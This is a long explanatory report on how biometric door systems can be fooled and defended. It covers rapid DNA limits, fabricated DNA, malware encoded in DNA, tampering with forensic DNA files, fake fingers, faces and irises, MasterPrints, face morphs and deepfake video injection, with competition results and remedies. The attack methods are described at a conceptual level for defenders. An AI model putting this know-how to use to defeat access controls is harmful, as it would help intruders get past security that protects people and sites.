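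In July 2026, Marion County, Florida, got a CODIS match one day after processing crime-scene evidence (WFTV, *Marion County reports first nationwide rapid DNA forensic match*, 2026). The average wait for DNA results had been 466 days in non-violent cases and 170 days in violent ones (Forensic Magazine, *Florida Sheriff’s Office First to Receive Result via Rapid DNA System*). In Texas, a pilot programme for people under arrest produced a lead in a 2024 case eight days after agencies began submitting samples (San Angelo LIVE!, *Rapid DNA Pilot Program Produces “Hit” Days After Going Live*, 2026). The FBI is also expanding rapid DNA testing at busy booking sites (Kimery, *FBI clears 1.8 million sample DNA backlog*, 2026).

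The FBI's guide does not list building access as a use, and DNA-controlled doors seem to exist only in fiction. Someone may have built one as a demonstration, but no ordinary entrance could work with a wait of an hour or more.

### Portable sequencing

The fastest alternative reads DNA letters instead of counting repeats. Zaaijer, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid re-identification of human samples using portable DNA sequencing*, used a 100-gram sequencer that plugs into a laptop. Their software compares the letters with the person's genetic file, concentrating on places where people commonly differ by a single letter. The software could identify a sample after 3 to 13 minutes of sequencing.

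The method works even though the sequencer makes many mistakes, because each reading only has to shift the odds a little. Suppose each marker has two equally common versions and the sequencer misreads one letter in ten. Where Ruth's file has two copies of the same version, a reading of her own DNA matches the file 90% of the time, and a reading of a random person's DNA matches it 50% of the time. A match therefore multiplies the odds that the sample is hers by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Where her file has one copy of each version, the reading doesn't change the odds.

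Zaaijer and colleagues normally started from a probability of one in 100,000 and required a probability of 99.9% to declare a match, which means multiplying the odds by about 100 million. With the round numbers above, that takes about 100 markers in a typical run. The real experiments took between 91 and 239 markers.

The software found no false matches when it compared three people's samples with 31,000 genetic files. In another test, a woman's sample did not match the files of her son or her granddaughter. These results are good, but they come from very few samples. The 3 to 13 minutes don't include preparing the DNA, which took 55 minutes with the quickest method and about three hours with another. The supplies cost about $100 per sample even when twelve samples were run together, so checking Ruth's 400 colleagues once would cost about $40,000.

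There is little sign that DNA tests have since become fast enough for a door. In August 2026 Romsos still gave 90 minutes as the best time for Rapid DNA. *Development of a Multiplex Amplification System Using Oxford Nanopore Sequencing* describes a newer kit, meant for places such as disaster sites, that runs on the same family of sequencers. The kit includes a DNA-copying step that Zaaijer and colleagues had left out to save time.

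### Whose DNA, and who brought it

The second problem is that even an instant match would show only that Ruth's DNA was in the sample, not that she supplied the sample, is at the door or is alive.

People leave DNA on the things they use. The FBI's guide suggests toothbrushes, razors, glasses and jewellery as sources of a missing person's DNA. Ruth's colleagues could reach her glasses, and probably her coffee cup. In a field experiment, *Introducing a Rapid DNA Analysis Procedure for Crime Scene Samples*, investigators ran crime-scene traces through a Rapid DNA machine and got a usable single-person profile from 63 of 97 blood traces and 10 of 38 saliva traces, with no donor present.

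The low figure for saliva suggests that an intruder with Ruth's cup would often fail. Rapid DNA machines are less sensitive than laboratory methods and perform poorly on mixtures of several people's DNA. But this protection is accidental, and an intruder who obtained a richer sample or could keep trying would overcome it.

The machine also cannot check whether a sample comes from a living person. A fingerprint sensor can examine the finger while it reads the print, but a DNA machine breaks the cells open before it reads anything. Disaster teams can use these machines to identify the dead because a person's DNA profile stays the same after death.

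The remedy is to have somebody watch Ruth take the swab. The FBI goes further and requires police stations to identify the arrested person by fingerprint or another biometric when they collect the DNA. The fingerprint links the person to the swab, which the DNA test cannot do. A guard at a door with a fingerprint reader would have the fingerprint result at least an hour before the DNA result.

### Fabricated DNA

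An intruder might not need Ruth's cells. *Authentication of Forensic DNA Samples* (Frumkin, Wasserstrom and colleagues, 2010) showed that the standard forensic procedure of the time could not distinguish fabricated DNA from natural DNA in blood, in saliva or on touched surfaces. The fabricated samples gave full profiles with no anomalies. Since a forger can choose the profile, a leaked record of Ruth's repeat counts, which she cannot change, might be enough to work from.

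Frumkin and colleagues also proposed a test to distinguish fabricated DNA from natural DNA. Living cells attach chemical tags to some parts of their DNA, a process called methylation. Natural DNA has tags at some of the places the test examines, while the fabricated DNA had none. The test classified all their samples correctly.

ABA Journal's *DNA Can Be Faked, Say Scientists Who Created Test to Detect Fraud* notes that Frumkin was a founder of Nucleix, the company that developed the test for faked DNA, and quotes his remark that any biology undergraduate could fake it. His commercial interest is a reason to treat that remark with some caution. The main finding is easier to accept, because an STR profile records only lengths, and fabricated DNA of the right lengths will produce the right profile.

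At a door, the test could detect fabricated DNA, at least until a forger learned to imitate the tags, but saliva from Ruth's cup would pass because its DNA is natural.

### Attacks on the software

A DNA sample can also carry an attack on the computer that analyses it. Ney, Koscher and colleagues (2017), in *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*, encoded a malicious program in a strand of synthetic DNA. When they sequenced the strand and processed the resulting file, the program gave them remote control of the computer.

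Ney and colleagues had made their attack much easier than a real one would be. They copied a program that compresses DNA data, deliberately added a security flaw to the copy, and turned off common protections on the computer. They acknowledge that this was in many ways the best possible environment for an attacker. The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but not that it would work on an unaltered system.

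Their survey of real software is more worrying. In 13 widely used programs for analysing DNA, they found risky programming practices far more often than in software that attackers regularly target, such as web servers. They also found three flaws that could crash a program, but did not develop them into working attacks. LabOnline's *DNA sequencing programs vulnerable to cyber attack* lists mostly ordinary remedies: secure programming, control over who handles the samples, checks on where samples come from, and ways to detect malicious code in DNA.

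The attack would not work directly on today's Rapid DNA machines, which measure the lengths of DNA fragments and don't read their letters. A door with a sequencer would be more vulnerable. It might also mistake one person for another if it processed several people's samples at once. Ney and colleagues found DNA sequences from another team's samples in their own results because the two teams had shared a sequencing run.

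An intruder with access to the laboratory's computers would find the data files an easier target. University of New Haven's *The DNAForge Vulnerability* (2026) describes how someone can alter or invent the signal data in two standard types of forensic DNA file without triggering a warning in the usual analysis software. Nathan Adams, one of the researchers, used Anthropic's Claude to write code for the task and first altered a file after about 45 minutes, according to Forensic Magazine's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years*. In one test, his code combined two people's profiles in a file that appeared untouched since 2015.

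No one is known to have exploited this flaw. The remedy is a digital signature that the instrument adds when it creates the file. If anyone changes the data afterward, the signature no longer verifies. Thermo Fisher Scientific (2026), the manufacturer, released updates that add signatures, but not for three older products it no longer supports. Signatures also cannot show whether someone altered an older file before the update.

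### Where DNA can help

DNA is more useful at enrolment, when somebody can watch the swab and a 90-minute wait matters little because it happens only once. If a trusted source already holds Ruth's DNA profile, a supervised swab can expose a stranger who tries to enrol their own finger under her name.

The check depends on that earlier profile, which most employers don't have. A first swab yields a DNA profile but not the person's name. An employer could compare the sample with relatives' DNA instead, but this would be a lot to ask of a new employee, since the FBI's guide recommends samples from at least two relatives where possible because the comparison can be complex.

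DNA is more practical for re-enrolment. If an injury changes Ruth's face or fingertips, a supervised swab could show that she is the person who enrolled years earlier, provided she has no identical twin. The employer would have to keep her DNA profile throughout and protect it from theft, so the check makes sense only for a few very sensitive sites.

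## Fake fingers, faces and eyes at the sensor

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake or altered body feature. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is hardware or software designed to distinguish live features from fake ones. Fingerprint, face and eye readers can check for signs of life while they read the feature, unlike a DNA machine.

Readers need PAD because a matcher, the software that calculates the comparison score, measures only resemblance. If an intruder holds up a good photograph of Ruth, the face network turns it into a vector close to her template, and the score is high. A better matcher doesn't solve this, because the improvements that let it recognise Ruth in poor light may also let it recognise a poor copy of her.

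### Signs of life

*Deep learning models for robust facial liveness detection* gives small involuntary movements of the face and blood flow under the skin of a finger as examples of what *Deep learning models for robust facial liveness detection* calls signs of life. Face readers can use several kinds of evidence:

- A depth sensor measures the distance to each part of the face, so a photograph or a screen shows up as flat. A mask does not.
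- A thermal camera measures heat, which a living face gives off in a characteristic pattern.
- Skin scatters most of the light that falls on it, while glossy paper and glass reflect more of it like a mirror.
- A heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and software can estimate a pulse from a few seconds of video.
- A living person can blink or turn their head on request.
- A picture of a screen often contains moiré, a rippled pattern that appears when the screen's grid of pixels overlaps with the camera's.

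Most current detectors use a neural network that learns which features separate live from fake by training on pictures labelled "live" or "fake". One fingerprint detector from the German company Dermalog finds the minutiae in a print, cuts out a small patch around each, and combines the network's results for the patches. A network can use differences too subtle for a person to describe, but it may also learn irrelevant ones, such as which camera took the picture.

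*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a NIST report (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), distinguishes passive presentation attack detection (PAD), which uses only a picture or video, from active PAD, which requires the user to do something. It also distinguishes software that analyses an ordinary image from hardware that adds other sensors or lights. A building owner chooses the reader and fixes it to a wall, so special hardware is more practical at a door than on a bank customer's phone. However, most published tests concern software and phones.

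Detectors based on sensible principles can still perform badly. *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (Igene, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) describes one entry that combined depth with an analysis of reflections. It accepted 42% of fake images and rejected 60% of live ones, an average error rate of 51%, which is slightly worse than chance. Another team's method checked video for a pulse between 40 and 100 beats a minute. One version accepted no cloth masks but 59% of silicone ones.

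### Three error rates

Three rates describe how a system deals with fakes:

APCER = fakes that the detector accepts as live / all fakes presented

BPCER = live samples that the detector rejects as fake / all live samples presented

IAPAR = fakes that the whole system accepts / all fakes presented

The full names are attack presentation classification error rate, bona fide presentation classification error rate, and impostor attack presentation accept rate. A "bona fide presentation" is a real person using the reader normally.

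A fake normally has to pass both the detector and the matcher to get in. If the detector accepts 10% of fakes, and 60% of those match the target's template, the IAPAR is 6%. A low IAPAR can therefore come from a good detector, poor copies, or a matcher that rejects almost everything.

A detector that calls every sample fake has an APCER of zero. It also has a BPCER of 100%, and nobody can use the door. Ruth has to pass both checks too, so if the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that the system rejects one of her tries is:

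1 − (1 − BPCER) × (1 − FNMR)

Suppose the matcher at Ruth's workplace has an FNMR of 3%. With 800 attempts a day, it wrongly rejects 24. Adding a detector with a BPCER of 1% raises this to about 32, and one with a BPCER of 20% raises it to about 179.

Even the 1% detector raises about eight false alarms a day, or 170 in a working month. If somebody tries a fake once a month, the guards will see about 170 false alarms for every intruder, and they may well start waving people through.

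### LivDet2025 and fingerprints

The Liveness Detection Competition, LivDet, has tested fingerprint PAD since 2009, and its organisers later added contests for irises and faces. The *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2016) reports that correct classifications rose from about 70% in 2011 to 90% in 2015, but describes the error rates as still too high for many real uses.

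*LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth edition of the LivDet competition. The organisers used two optical touch scanners, from Green Bit and Dermalog, and the cameras of four smartphones. Each scanner supplied 1,750 images of live fingers and about 4,600 of fakes. Some fakes were made from the fingerprints of people who cooperated fully. Others, which the organisers call ScreenSpoof, were made from fingerprints left on phone screens, so they are closer to what an intruder could obtain. For the first time, the organisers supplied no training data, so each team had to find its own and declare what it had used.

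Three systems competed on the touch scanners: one from the Brazilian university UNIFESP, JIIOV Technology's jiiov, and Dermalog's Derm C. In the first challenge, each had to decide whether a finger was live and whether it belonged to the claimed person.

| System | APCER | BPCER | IAPAR | Genuine users rejected by the whole system (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16.4% | 7.5% | 0.22% | 99.7% |
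| jiiov | 27.3% | 1.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| Derm C | 96.2% | 1.0% | 50.7% | 18.8% |

UNIFESP's system achieved its low IAPAR of 0.22% by rejecting nearly everyone, including 997 of every 1,000 genuine users. Its detector was respectable, so the fault lay in the matching or in how the system combined the detection and matching scores.

The organisers' overall accuracy figure does not show this failure. For every comparison with a genuine user, the test included two with a stranger and two with a fake, so a system that rejected everything would be right 80% of the time. UNIFESP scored 79.9%, higher than the 75.8% for Derm C, which a person could have used.

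The jiiov system had the best balance, with an accuracy of 89.5%, but it accepted about one fake in six. It also rejected nearly one genuine attempt in five, compared with NPSA's typical range for doors of 1% to 5%.

The second challenge tested the detectors without the matching, and one result looks completely different. The ranges below cover the two scanners.

| Share of fakes accepted as live | First challenge | Second challenge |
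|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP, full cooperation | 8.5–14.8% | 8.2–15.4% |
| UNIFESP, ScreenSpoof | 14.1–28.2% | 13.2–28.1% |
| jiiov, full cooperation | 6.5–7.0% | 6.6–7.1% |
| jiiov, ScreenSpoof | 46.5–49.3% | 46.2–48.8% |
| Derm C, full cooperation | 98.2–98.3% | 1.2–3.3% |
| Derm C, ScreenSpoof | 93.0–95.3% | 40.3–57.5% |

UNIFESP and jiiov performed almost identically in both challenges. This confirms that UNIFESP's very low IAPAR did not come from detecting fakes, since its detector let through between 8% and 28% of them each time.

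Derm C went from accepting nearly every conventional fake to catching nearly every one. Orrù and colleagues don't explain the change. The teams submitted a separate program for each challenge, so it may have been caused by a fault in Derm C's first program, such as liveness scores on the wrong scale for the fixed threshold of 50, but the published figures can't confirm this. Either way, the 96.2% is a poor measure of what Dermalog's detector can do when it works, though a customer whose reader had the same fault would be just as exposed.

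Derm C's detector let almost everything through, apparently because of a fault, so the system's results also give a rough idea of how well a matcher works alone. The whole system accepted about 60% of the conventional fakes, 40–43% of the ScreenSpoof ones and 81% of genuine attempts.

The second challenge had its own ranking problem, because its score gave equal weight to accuracy, speed and how compact the stored features were. The jiiov system won with a score of 0.85 because it needed only 27 milliseconds per image, although it was the least accurate of the three at telling live fingers from fakes (83.3%, against 84.9% for Derm C and 87.3% for UNIFESP).

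### Altered images of fakes

LivDet2025 also had an adversarial track, which tested whether small, deliberate changes to the image of a fake could make a detector accept it. The organisers prepared the changes without access to the competitors' networks. They trained a substitute network on older fingerprints, found changes that misled it, and tried the same changes on the three systems. This method works only if different networks share weaknesses.

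The alterations raised jiiov's APCER on four of the seven kinds of fake, in one case from 31% to 78%. UNIFESP's APCER fell on six of the seven and never exceeded 6.1% afterwards, perhaps because its design had less in common with the substitute. Derm C accepted almost no altered fakes, largely because it failed to process many of the images (up to 88% for one kind), which would count as a rejection at a door.

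Orrù and colleagues call their attacks relatively naive and expect that better ones could do more damage. As a defence, they recommend training detectors on altered images. The images were altered digitally, so an intruder would have to either insert the altered image after the sensor (an injection attack) or find a way to reproduce the changes in a physical fake.

### Face detection since 2023

Ngan and colleagues at NIST ran the largest public test of face PAD in early 2023. They tested 82 passive software algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. All nine kinds of attack were publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST afterwards named only the kinds that several developers could detect well.

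The table gives the best result for impersonation with still pictures. The middle column shows security at a fixed level of inconvenience to genuine users, and the last column shows inconvenience at a fixed level of security.

| Kind of fake | APCER when BPCER is 1% | BPCER when APCER is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Photo or screen, with its edges and the hands visible | 0% | 0.01% |
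| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

No product achieved all of these results, because different algorithms performed best in different rows. The trade-off between blocking fakes and admitting genuine users is clearest for Type 4, where the best algorithm would have to reject one genuine user in five to let through only one fake in 100.

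Igene and colleagues' LivDet-Face 2024 used a wider range of fakes, including some unknown to the competitors. The winning image algorithm accepted an average of 8.5% of fakes (APCER) and rejected 1.3% of real faces (BPCER). The winning video algorithm accepted 6.1% and rejected 2.2%. The averages for fakes are weighted by the number of samples of each kind, but an intruder can choose the kind that works best. The winning image algorithm accepted no silicone masks but accepted 35% of faces projected onto a flat surface.

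The runner-up among the image algorithms, IDLiveFace, accepted only 0.5% of fakes but rejected 10.6% of live faces. The competition ranked entries by the plain average of the two error rates, which was 4.9% for the winner and 5.5% for IDLiveFace. A data centre with a guard might still prefer IDLiveFace, but a busy office would not.

Dermalog's entry, the only complete hardware system in the contest, combined depth and thermal cameras. It accepted 5 of 80 fakes and rejected none of 33 live faces. All five accepted fakes were rigid masks, three of the ten high-quality ones and two of the eleven low-quality ones. Igene and colleagues attribute most of these errors to masks at body temperature, which removed the heat difference the detector relied on. The result is promising, but with only 33 live samples, the true BPCER could easily be several per cent.

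Vendors have published some results for the 2026 edition. Incode (2026), which won the video category, reports an average error of 4.74% in a test with ten kinds of fake, against 8.94% for the next team. Mitek (2026) reports taking the first three places for still images but gives no error rates. Incode's figure is slightly worse than the 2024 winner's 4.13%, but the fakes were different, so this doesn't show that detectors have declined. Incode's figure is also an average of APCER and BPCER, so a buyer cannot tell from it how many fakes got through.

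The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial liveness detection products for people who prove their identity remotely by phone. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that, in the latest round, eight of twelve passive products met at least the minimum standard for the share of genuine users wrongly rejected (BPCER), but only one met the standard for the share of fakes accepted (APCER). That product, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Most of the others apparently favoured convenience over security.

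Of the six active products, only Idemia's met every standard, with an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%. It took an average of 23 seconds per person. At Ruth's workplace, 400 people sharing one such reader would need more than two and a half hours to get in.

Active and passive results are hard to compare directly. In an earlier DHS round, volunteers used the active products in person, while the passive products processed stored samples, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

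### Light and the genuine user

Security tests usually focus on fakes, but the surroundings can also make a detector reject people it should admit. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive detectors on pictures of 634 paid volunteers, using three models of phone. The vendors had set the detectors to reject about 1% of live faces.

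In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine products had a BPCER of 3% or less on every phone. Four met that level when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in near darkness. One product rejected nobody in office light but rejected 66% of people in low light on an iPhone 14.

Howard and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a typical detector with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light would have one of 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. For 800 genuine uses a day, that is about 11, 22 and 43 false rejections. The study didn't test fakes, so it doesn't show whether low light also helps intruders.

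Door owners have an advantage here because they can install a lamp and choose the camera. But someone should check the reader on a dark winter morning as well as on the day it is installed.

### Irises

The LivDet-Iris 2025 competition had three software tasks and a test of complete systems with real people and fakes. Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) reports that Dermalog came first in all four, ahead of half a dozen university entries in the software tasks, but was the only entrant in the test of complete systems.

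The clearest success was in detecting textured contact lenses, whose printed patterns cover the wearer's iris. Dermalog's detector was 99.99% accurate on modern lenses, and the organisers concluded that current technology is good enough to detect them. They considered two other tasks still difficult. One was detecting common attacks from a payment company's collection, such as printed eyes and eyes shown on e-book readers. The other was detecting iris images blended by deep-learning software.

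Surprisingly, lenses were easier to detect than paper, probably because the payment task reflected the varied conditions of real use, while the lens task tested only one kind of fake. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that an iris reader that passes a test on lenses will also detect printed pictures.

### Fakes and sensors missing from the training data

Detectors of fake fingers, faces and eyes have repeatedly done well on the kinds of fake they learned from and much worse on others. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) reports that in the 2017 iris competition, the best entry on known kinds of fake accepted 0.94% of them and rejected 0.59% of live eyes. On unknown kinds, the best entry accepted 3.64% of the fakes and rejected 23.8% of live eyes.

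Three years later the organisers added new attacks, including artificial eyes and pictures on screens. The *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020) reports that the winner accepted 59.1% of fakes but rejected only 0.46% of live eyes. For faces, the *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021) cites surveys with the same conclusion about unknown fakes.

This happens because a classifier learns whatever separates the real pictures from the fakes in its training set. If every fake is a photograph in somebody's hands, the classifier can rely on the hands and the edge of the paper without learning anything about skin. NIST's results fit this explanation. When Ngan and colleagues zoomed in on the same photographs and screens so that the edges and hands disappeared, every algorithm made more errors, some of them many more.

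A new sensor can cause the same trouble, because each camera has its own noise, colour and sharpness. LivDet2025 had one entry for contactless fingerprints, Dermalog's Derm CL. It was at least 95% accurate on the two iPhones and the Samsung, which had also supplied some of its training data. On the unfamiliar Huawei phone, its accuracy fell to 56% because it rejected 93% of live fingers. It accepted only 0.12% of fakes there, its lowest rate on any of the phones, so the APCER alone would be misleading.

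Researchers have tried several remedies:

- One is to train on live samples only. A team from West Virginia University trained a network to reconstruct genuine faces and treated any face it reconstructed badly as fake. In LivDet-Face 2024, the best version accepted 0.9% of fakes without having learned from any, but it rejected 19% of live faces.
- Another is to combine detectors. Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four good algorithms, and the combination beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack. The method of combining matters, though. In LivDet-Face 2024, a team called Aeminium combined five specialised detectors in a way that let the most suspicious one decide, and rejected 48% of live faces.
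- A third is to measure something new. Mastropasqua, Bugueno-Cordova and colleagues (2026), in *Event-based Liveness Detection using Temporal Ocular Dynamics*, used an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each point instead of whole pictures. By analysing eye movements, they distinguished live people from replayed recordings with up to 95.4% accuracy. They call the findings preliminary, and replays are only one kind of fake.

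Larger and more varied training sets also help, and Igene and colleagues recommend them, but an intruder can always try something the sets don't include.

### Certificates and laboratory passes

Vendors answer such results with independent tests of their finished products. After the latest DHS round, Paravision's product chief argued that passive detection is no longer weaker than active detection, and the company's own figures support this. Many vendors have also passed laboratory tests under an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. The laboratories generally test at several levels, each allowing more elaborate fakes than the one before.

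iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) is a typical example. Level 2 is the second of three. Testers presented five kinds of fake to the vendor's iBar 600E device, 150 times each, and alternated every three fakes with one genuine presentation. The device accepted none of the 750 fakes, so its APCER was 0%.

This is real evidence, because trained testers made hundreds of attempts and never succeeded, and many of the competition entries would have failed the same test. If the attempts were independent, a device that accepted 2% of one kind of fake would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 150. The test therefore makes an error rate above 2% unlikely for each of the five kinds tested, but it sets no limit for other kinds.

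The letter also covers only one device, running one version of its software, FacePAD 2.5.3. That software checks faces, so although the vendor is called Iris ID, the pass is no evidence about fake irises. The BPCER appears only in the full report, which a buyer should ask to see. The test measured the detector alone, so it gives neither the FNMR nor the IAPAR of a complete door system.

A claim of zero accepted fakes needs to be read with the same care. The press release *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) correctly describes its product as the only one of 18 to accept no fakes. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies it as the anonymous system PAD-A2, which narrowly missed the 5% standard for BPCER. In an earlier DHS round, two passive products accepted no fakes,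 but one failed the usability standard on one of three phone models and the other failed it on all three, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

Simple fakes can be harder to detect than elaborate ones. LivDet-Face 2024 used the levels of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. These put printed pictures at level A, displays at level B and three-dimensional masks at level C, roughly in order of the effort an attacker needs. The winning image algorithm accepted 13% of the ordinary prints but no more than 5% of any kind of mask. A buyer should ask for the results on simple fakes too, since an intruder is most likely to bring those.

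The detector's settings matter as much as its certificate. If Ruth's colleagues complain about the queue and the installer makes the detector less strict, the laboratory's 0% result no longer applies to that door.

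## AI-generated fingerprints, faces and voices

An intruder who makes a fake finger or mask normally starts by copying one person's pattern. Generative AI models, which produce new images, video or sound resembling the examples they learned from, give intruders other options. A model can draw a fingerprint that belongs to nobody but matches many people. It can blend two faces into one picture, or put Ruth's face and voice into a video she never made. The danger to a door depends mostly on whether the false data enters at the sensor, at enrolment or behind the camera.

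### Fingerprints that match many people

In 2017 Nasir Memon of New York University, Aditi Roy and Arun Ross looked for "MasterPrints", which they defined as fingerprints that match at least 4% of the other prints in a sample. According to Memon, 4% is also roughly how often 1234 is the right PIN. NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* reports that the researchers found an average of 92 MasterPrints in every 800 partial prints, but only one in 800 full prints.

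Partial prints are common because a phone's sensor is smaller than a fingertip. A small area contains fewer minutiae, so a stranger's print is more likely to resemble it by chance. Roy, Memon and Ross's *MasterPrint* explains that phones often store several impressions of each finger, so that at least one overlaps with whatever part the user presses next. A match with any one impression is enough to unlock the phone. If Ruth enrols two fingers with 12 impressions each, a stranger's print has 24 chances to match at every touch.

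If each comparison has a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% and errors are independent, an ordinary stranger's chance of matching at least one of a person's 12 stored impressions is 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹², or 1.2%. Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) quotes a much higher figure for one MasterPrint at the same FMR. It matched 10.6% of the people, although it matched only 1.4% of the partial prints.

The team also built synthetic MasterPrints. In a computer simulation, these matched between 26% and 65% of users within five attempts, depending on how many impressions the system stored. NYU Tandon does not give the false match rate for these figures.

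The synthetic MasterPrints were lists of minutiae, but Bontrager, Roy and colleagues generated complete images in *DeepMasterPrints* (2017). They trained a neural network to draw realistic fingerprints, then used a search algorithm to find images that a commercial matcher accepted for as many people as possible. The table shows the share of people matched by a single print when the system stores 12 partial impressions per person. The figures for an ordinary print are calculated as above.

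| FMR per comparison | Ordinary stranger's print | MasterPrint | DeepMasterPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 23% |
| 1% | 11.4% | – | 77% |

The 77% result was at an FMR of 1%, which is a very loose setting. NIST's limit for logins is 0.01%, ten times stricter than the 0.1% in the upper row, so neither result applies to a reader that meets that limit. Michigan State University's *Machine learning masters the fingerprint to fool biometric systems* says the researchers had not yet tried their prints on real devices. At a door, an intruder would also need a physical copy that got past PAD.

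A MasterPrint, a fingerprint that matches many people, is unlikely to fool a reader that captures the whole fingertip and compares it with one badge holder's template. The most vulnerable readers have a small sensor and search everyone enrolled. A print that matches 1% of people has a 1% chance of matching a particular badge holder, but a 98% chance of matching at least one of 400 employees.

Ross recommends higher resolution for small sensors, so that they capture more detail from the same area of skin. The 2017 paper recommends choosing carefully which impressions to store and how many. Bontrager concludes that systems need a second factor. A badge works particularly well because it also lets the system compare the fingerprint with only the badge holder's record, instead of searching everyone's.

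### Master faces

In 2021, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf applied a similar search to faces. They reported that, on each of three face recognition systems, fewer than ten generated "master faces" could match over 40% of the people in a well-known collection of photographs.

This result depended heavily on knowing which network the system uses. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), Terhörst and colleagues tested master faces on six more modern networks and with much larger collections of pictures. A master face made using one network and tested on another did about as well as an ordinary stranger's face, so its success rate was close to the FMR, whatever the threshold.

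This is probably because each network arranges faces differently. A master face lies in a direction where one network places many people's vectors close together, but another network may spread the same people out. An intruder would therefore need the door's network or a closely related one. Face readers also lack the fingerprint sensor's weakness, since they normally capture the whole face.

### Two people in one record

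A morph is a picture blended from two people's faces. If it goes on file as Ruth's reference photograph, the system may admit both Ruth and the other person under her name. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni described this attack for passports in 2014, and it also applies to any employer that lets staff send in their own photographs.

The arithmetic of face vectors shows why it works. In the earlier example Ruth's template was (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the stranger's vector was (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their similarity was 0.36, well below the threshold of 0.7. Suppose the blended picture produces a vector exactly halfway between them:

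| Picture at the door | Similarity to Ruth's real template | Similarity to the morph |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth this morning | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| The stranger | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Both people now pass. If two faces have similarity s, the vector halfway between them has a similarity of √((1 + s)/2) to each. Even for two unrelated faces, with s = 0, this is 0.71. Real morphs don't land exactly halfway, and choosing two people who look alike makes the attack easier. A stricter threshold helps, but it also rejects more genuine users.

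PAD at the door offers no protection, because both people are alive and show their own faces. The log will also look normal, except that Ruth may appear to work very long hours.

Software can look for morphs in two ways. Single-image detection examines only the submitted photograph for traces of blending. Differential detection compares it with a second picture known to be genuine, such as one taken in front of an official. NIST's 2025 guidance on morph detection summarises how well they work:

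- Single-image detectors can catch up to 100% of morphs, with false alarms on 1% of genuine pictures, if they have learned from morphs made by the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the rate can fall well below 40%.
- Differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% across a wide range of morphing software.

The single-image results follow the same pattern as those for fake fingers and faces. Differential detection is more reliable, but even at its best it misses one morph in ten, which then stays on file.

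A much simpler defence is to take the photograph on the premises, with a trained person watching. The employee never handles the picture, so they cannot blend it with another. If this takes five minutes per person, enrolling Ruth's 400 colleagues is a one-time job of about 33 staff hours. In its guidance, NIST also treats keeping morphs out of the system as the most effective defence.

An employer that already has a database of submitted photographs could run a detector on them to decide whom to photograph again. A false alarm rate of 1% would mean about four unnecessary appointments among 400 people. An imperfect detector is far better used this way than at the front door, where the false alarms would recur every day.

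### Video fed in behind the camera

Injection attacks, which feed in false data after the sensor, commonly use a virtual camera, software that appears to other programs as a camera but supplies whatever video the user chooses. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. An impostor may play a prepared picture or video of the victim, or sit in front of a real camera while software replaces their face with the victim's.

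The face-swapping version is a live deepfake, a realistic video that AI has generated or altered. It can pass a check that asks the person to blink or turn their head, because the impostor makes the movement and the false face copies it. A depth or thermal sensor doesn't help if the system never receives its measurements. PAD software can still examine the video, but it won't find clues such as the edge of a sheet of paper. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues warn that better face swaps have made this kind of visual check less effective.

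Injection is much easier on a device the attacker owns. When Ruth enrols through a website, her employer's software must rely on a picture from her laptop, and an impostor can change anything on their own laptop. A reader on a wall normally has its camera and processor in one case, which an intruder would have to open, ideally without setting off a tamper alarm or being noticed. The reader is less protected if it sends its pictures over the building's network to a server for analysis. That connection needs encryption and a way to verify that the pictures came from the reader.

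Phone-based credentials can let an impostor get around the protection of a sealed reader. Suppose Ruth's employer lets staff get a mobile badge from home by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. An impostor who passes these checks with a deepfake of Ruth receives a genuine badge on their own phone. The phone may require a fingerprint or face scan before it opens a door, but the impostor will pass because they enrolled their own. The reader can't detect the fraud at any later entry because the badge is valid.

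Criminals already use this approach against banks. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up Digital Identity Verification Helps Stop Fraud Before It Starts* quotes a witness who described criminals combining stolen identities with AI-generated faces and deepfake video to defeat liveness checks, using face-swapping software that anyone can get. The testimony concerns digital banks and tax preparers, not doors, and gives no success rate. However, a mobile badge issued through the same kind of check would have the same weakness.

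### Detecting injected video

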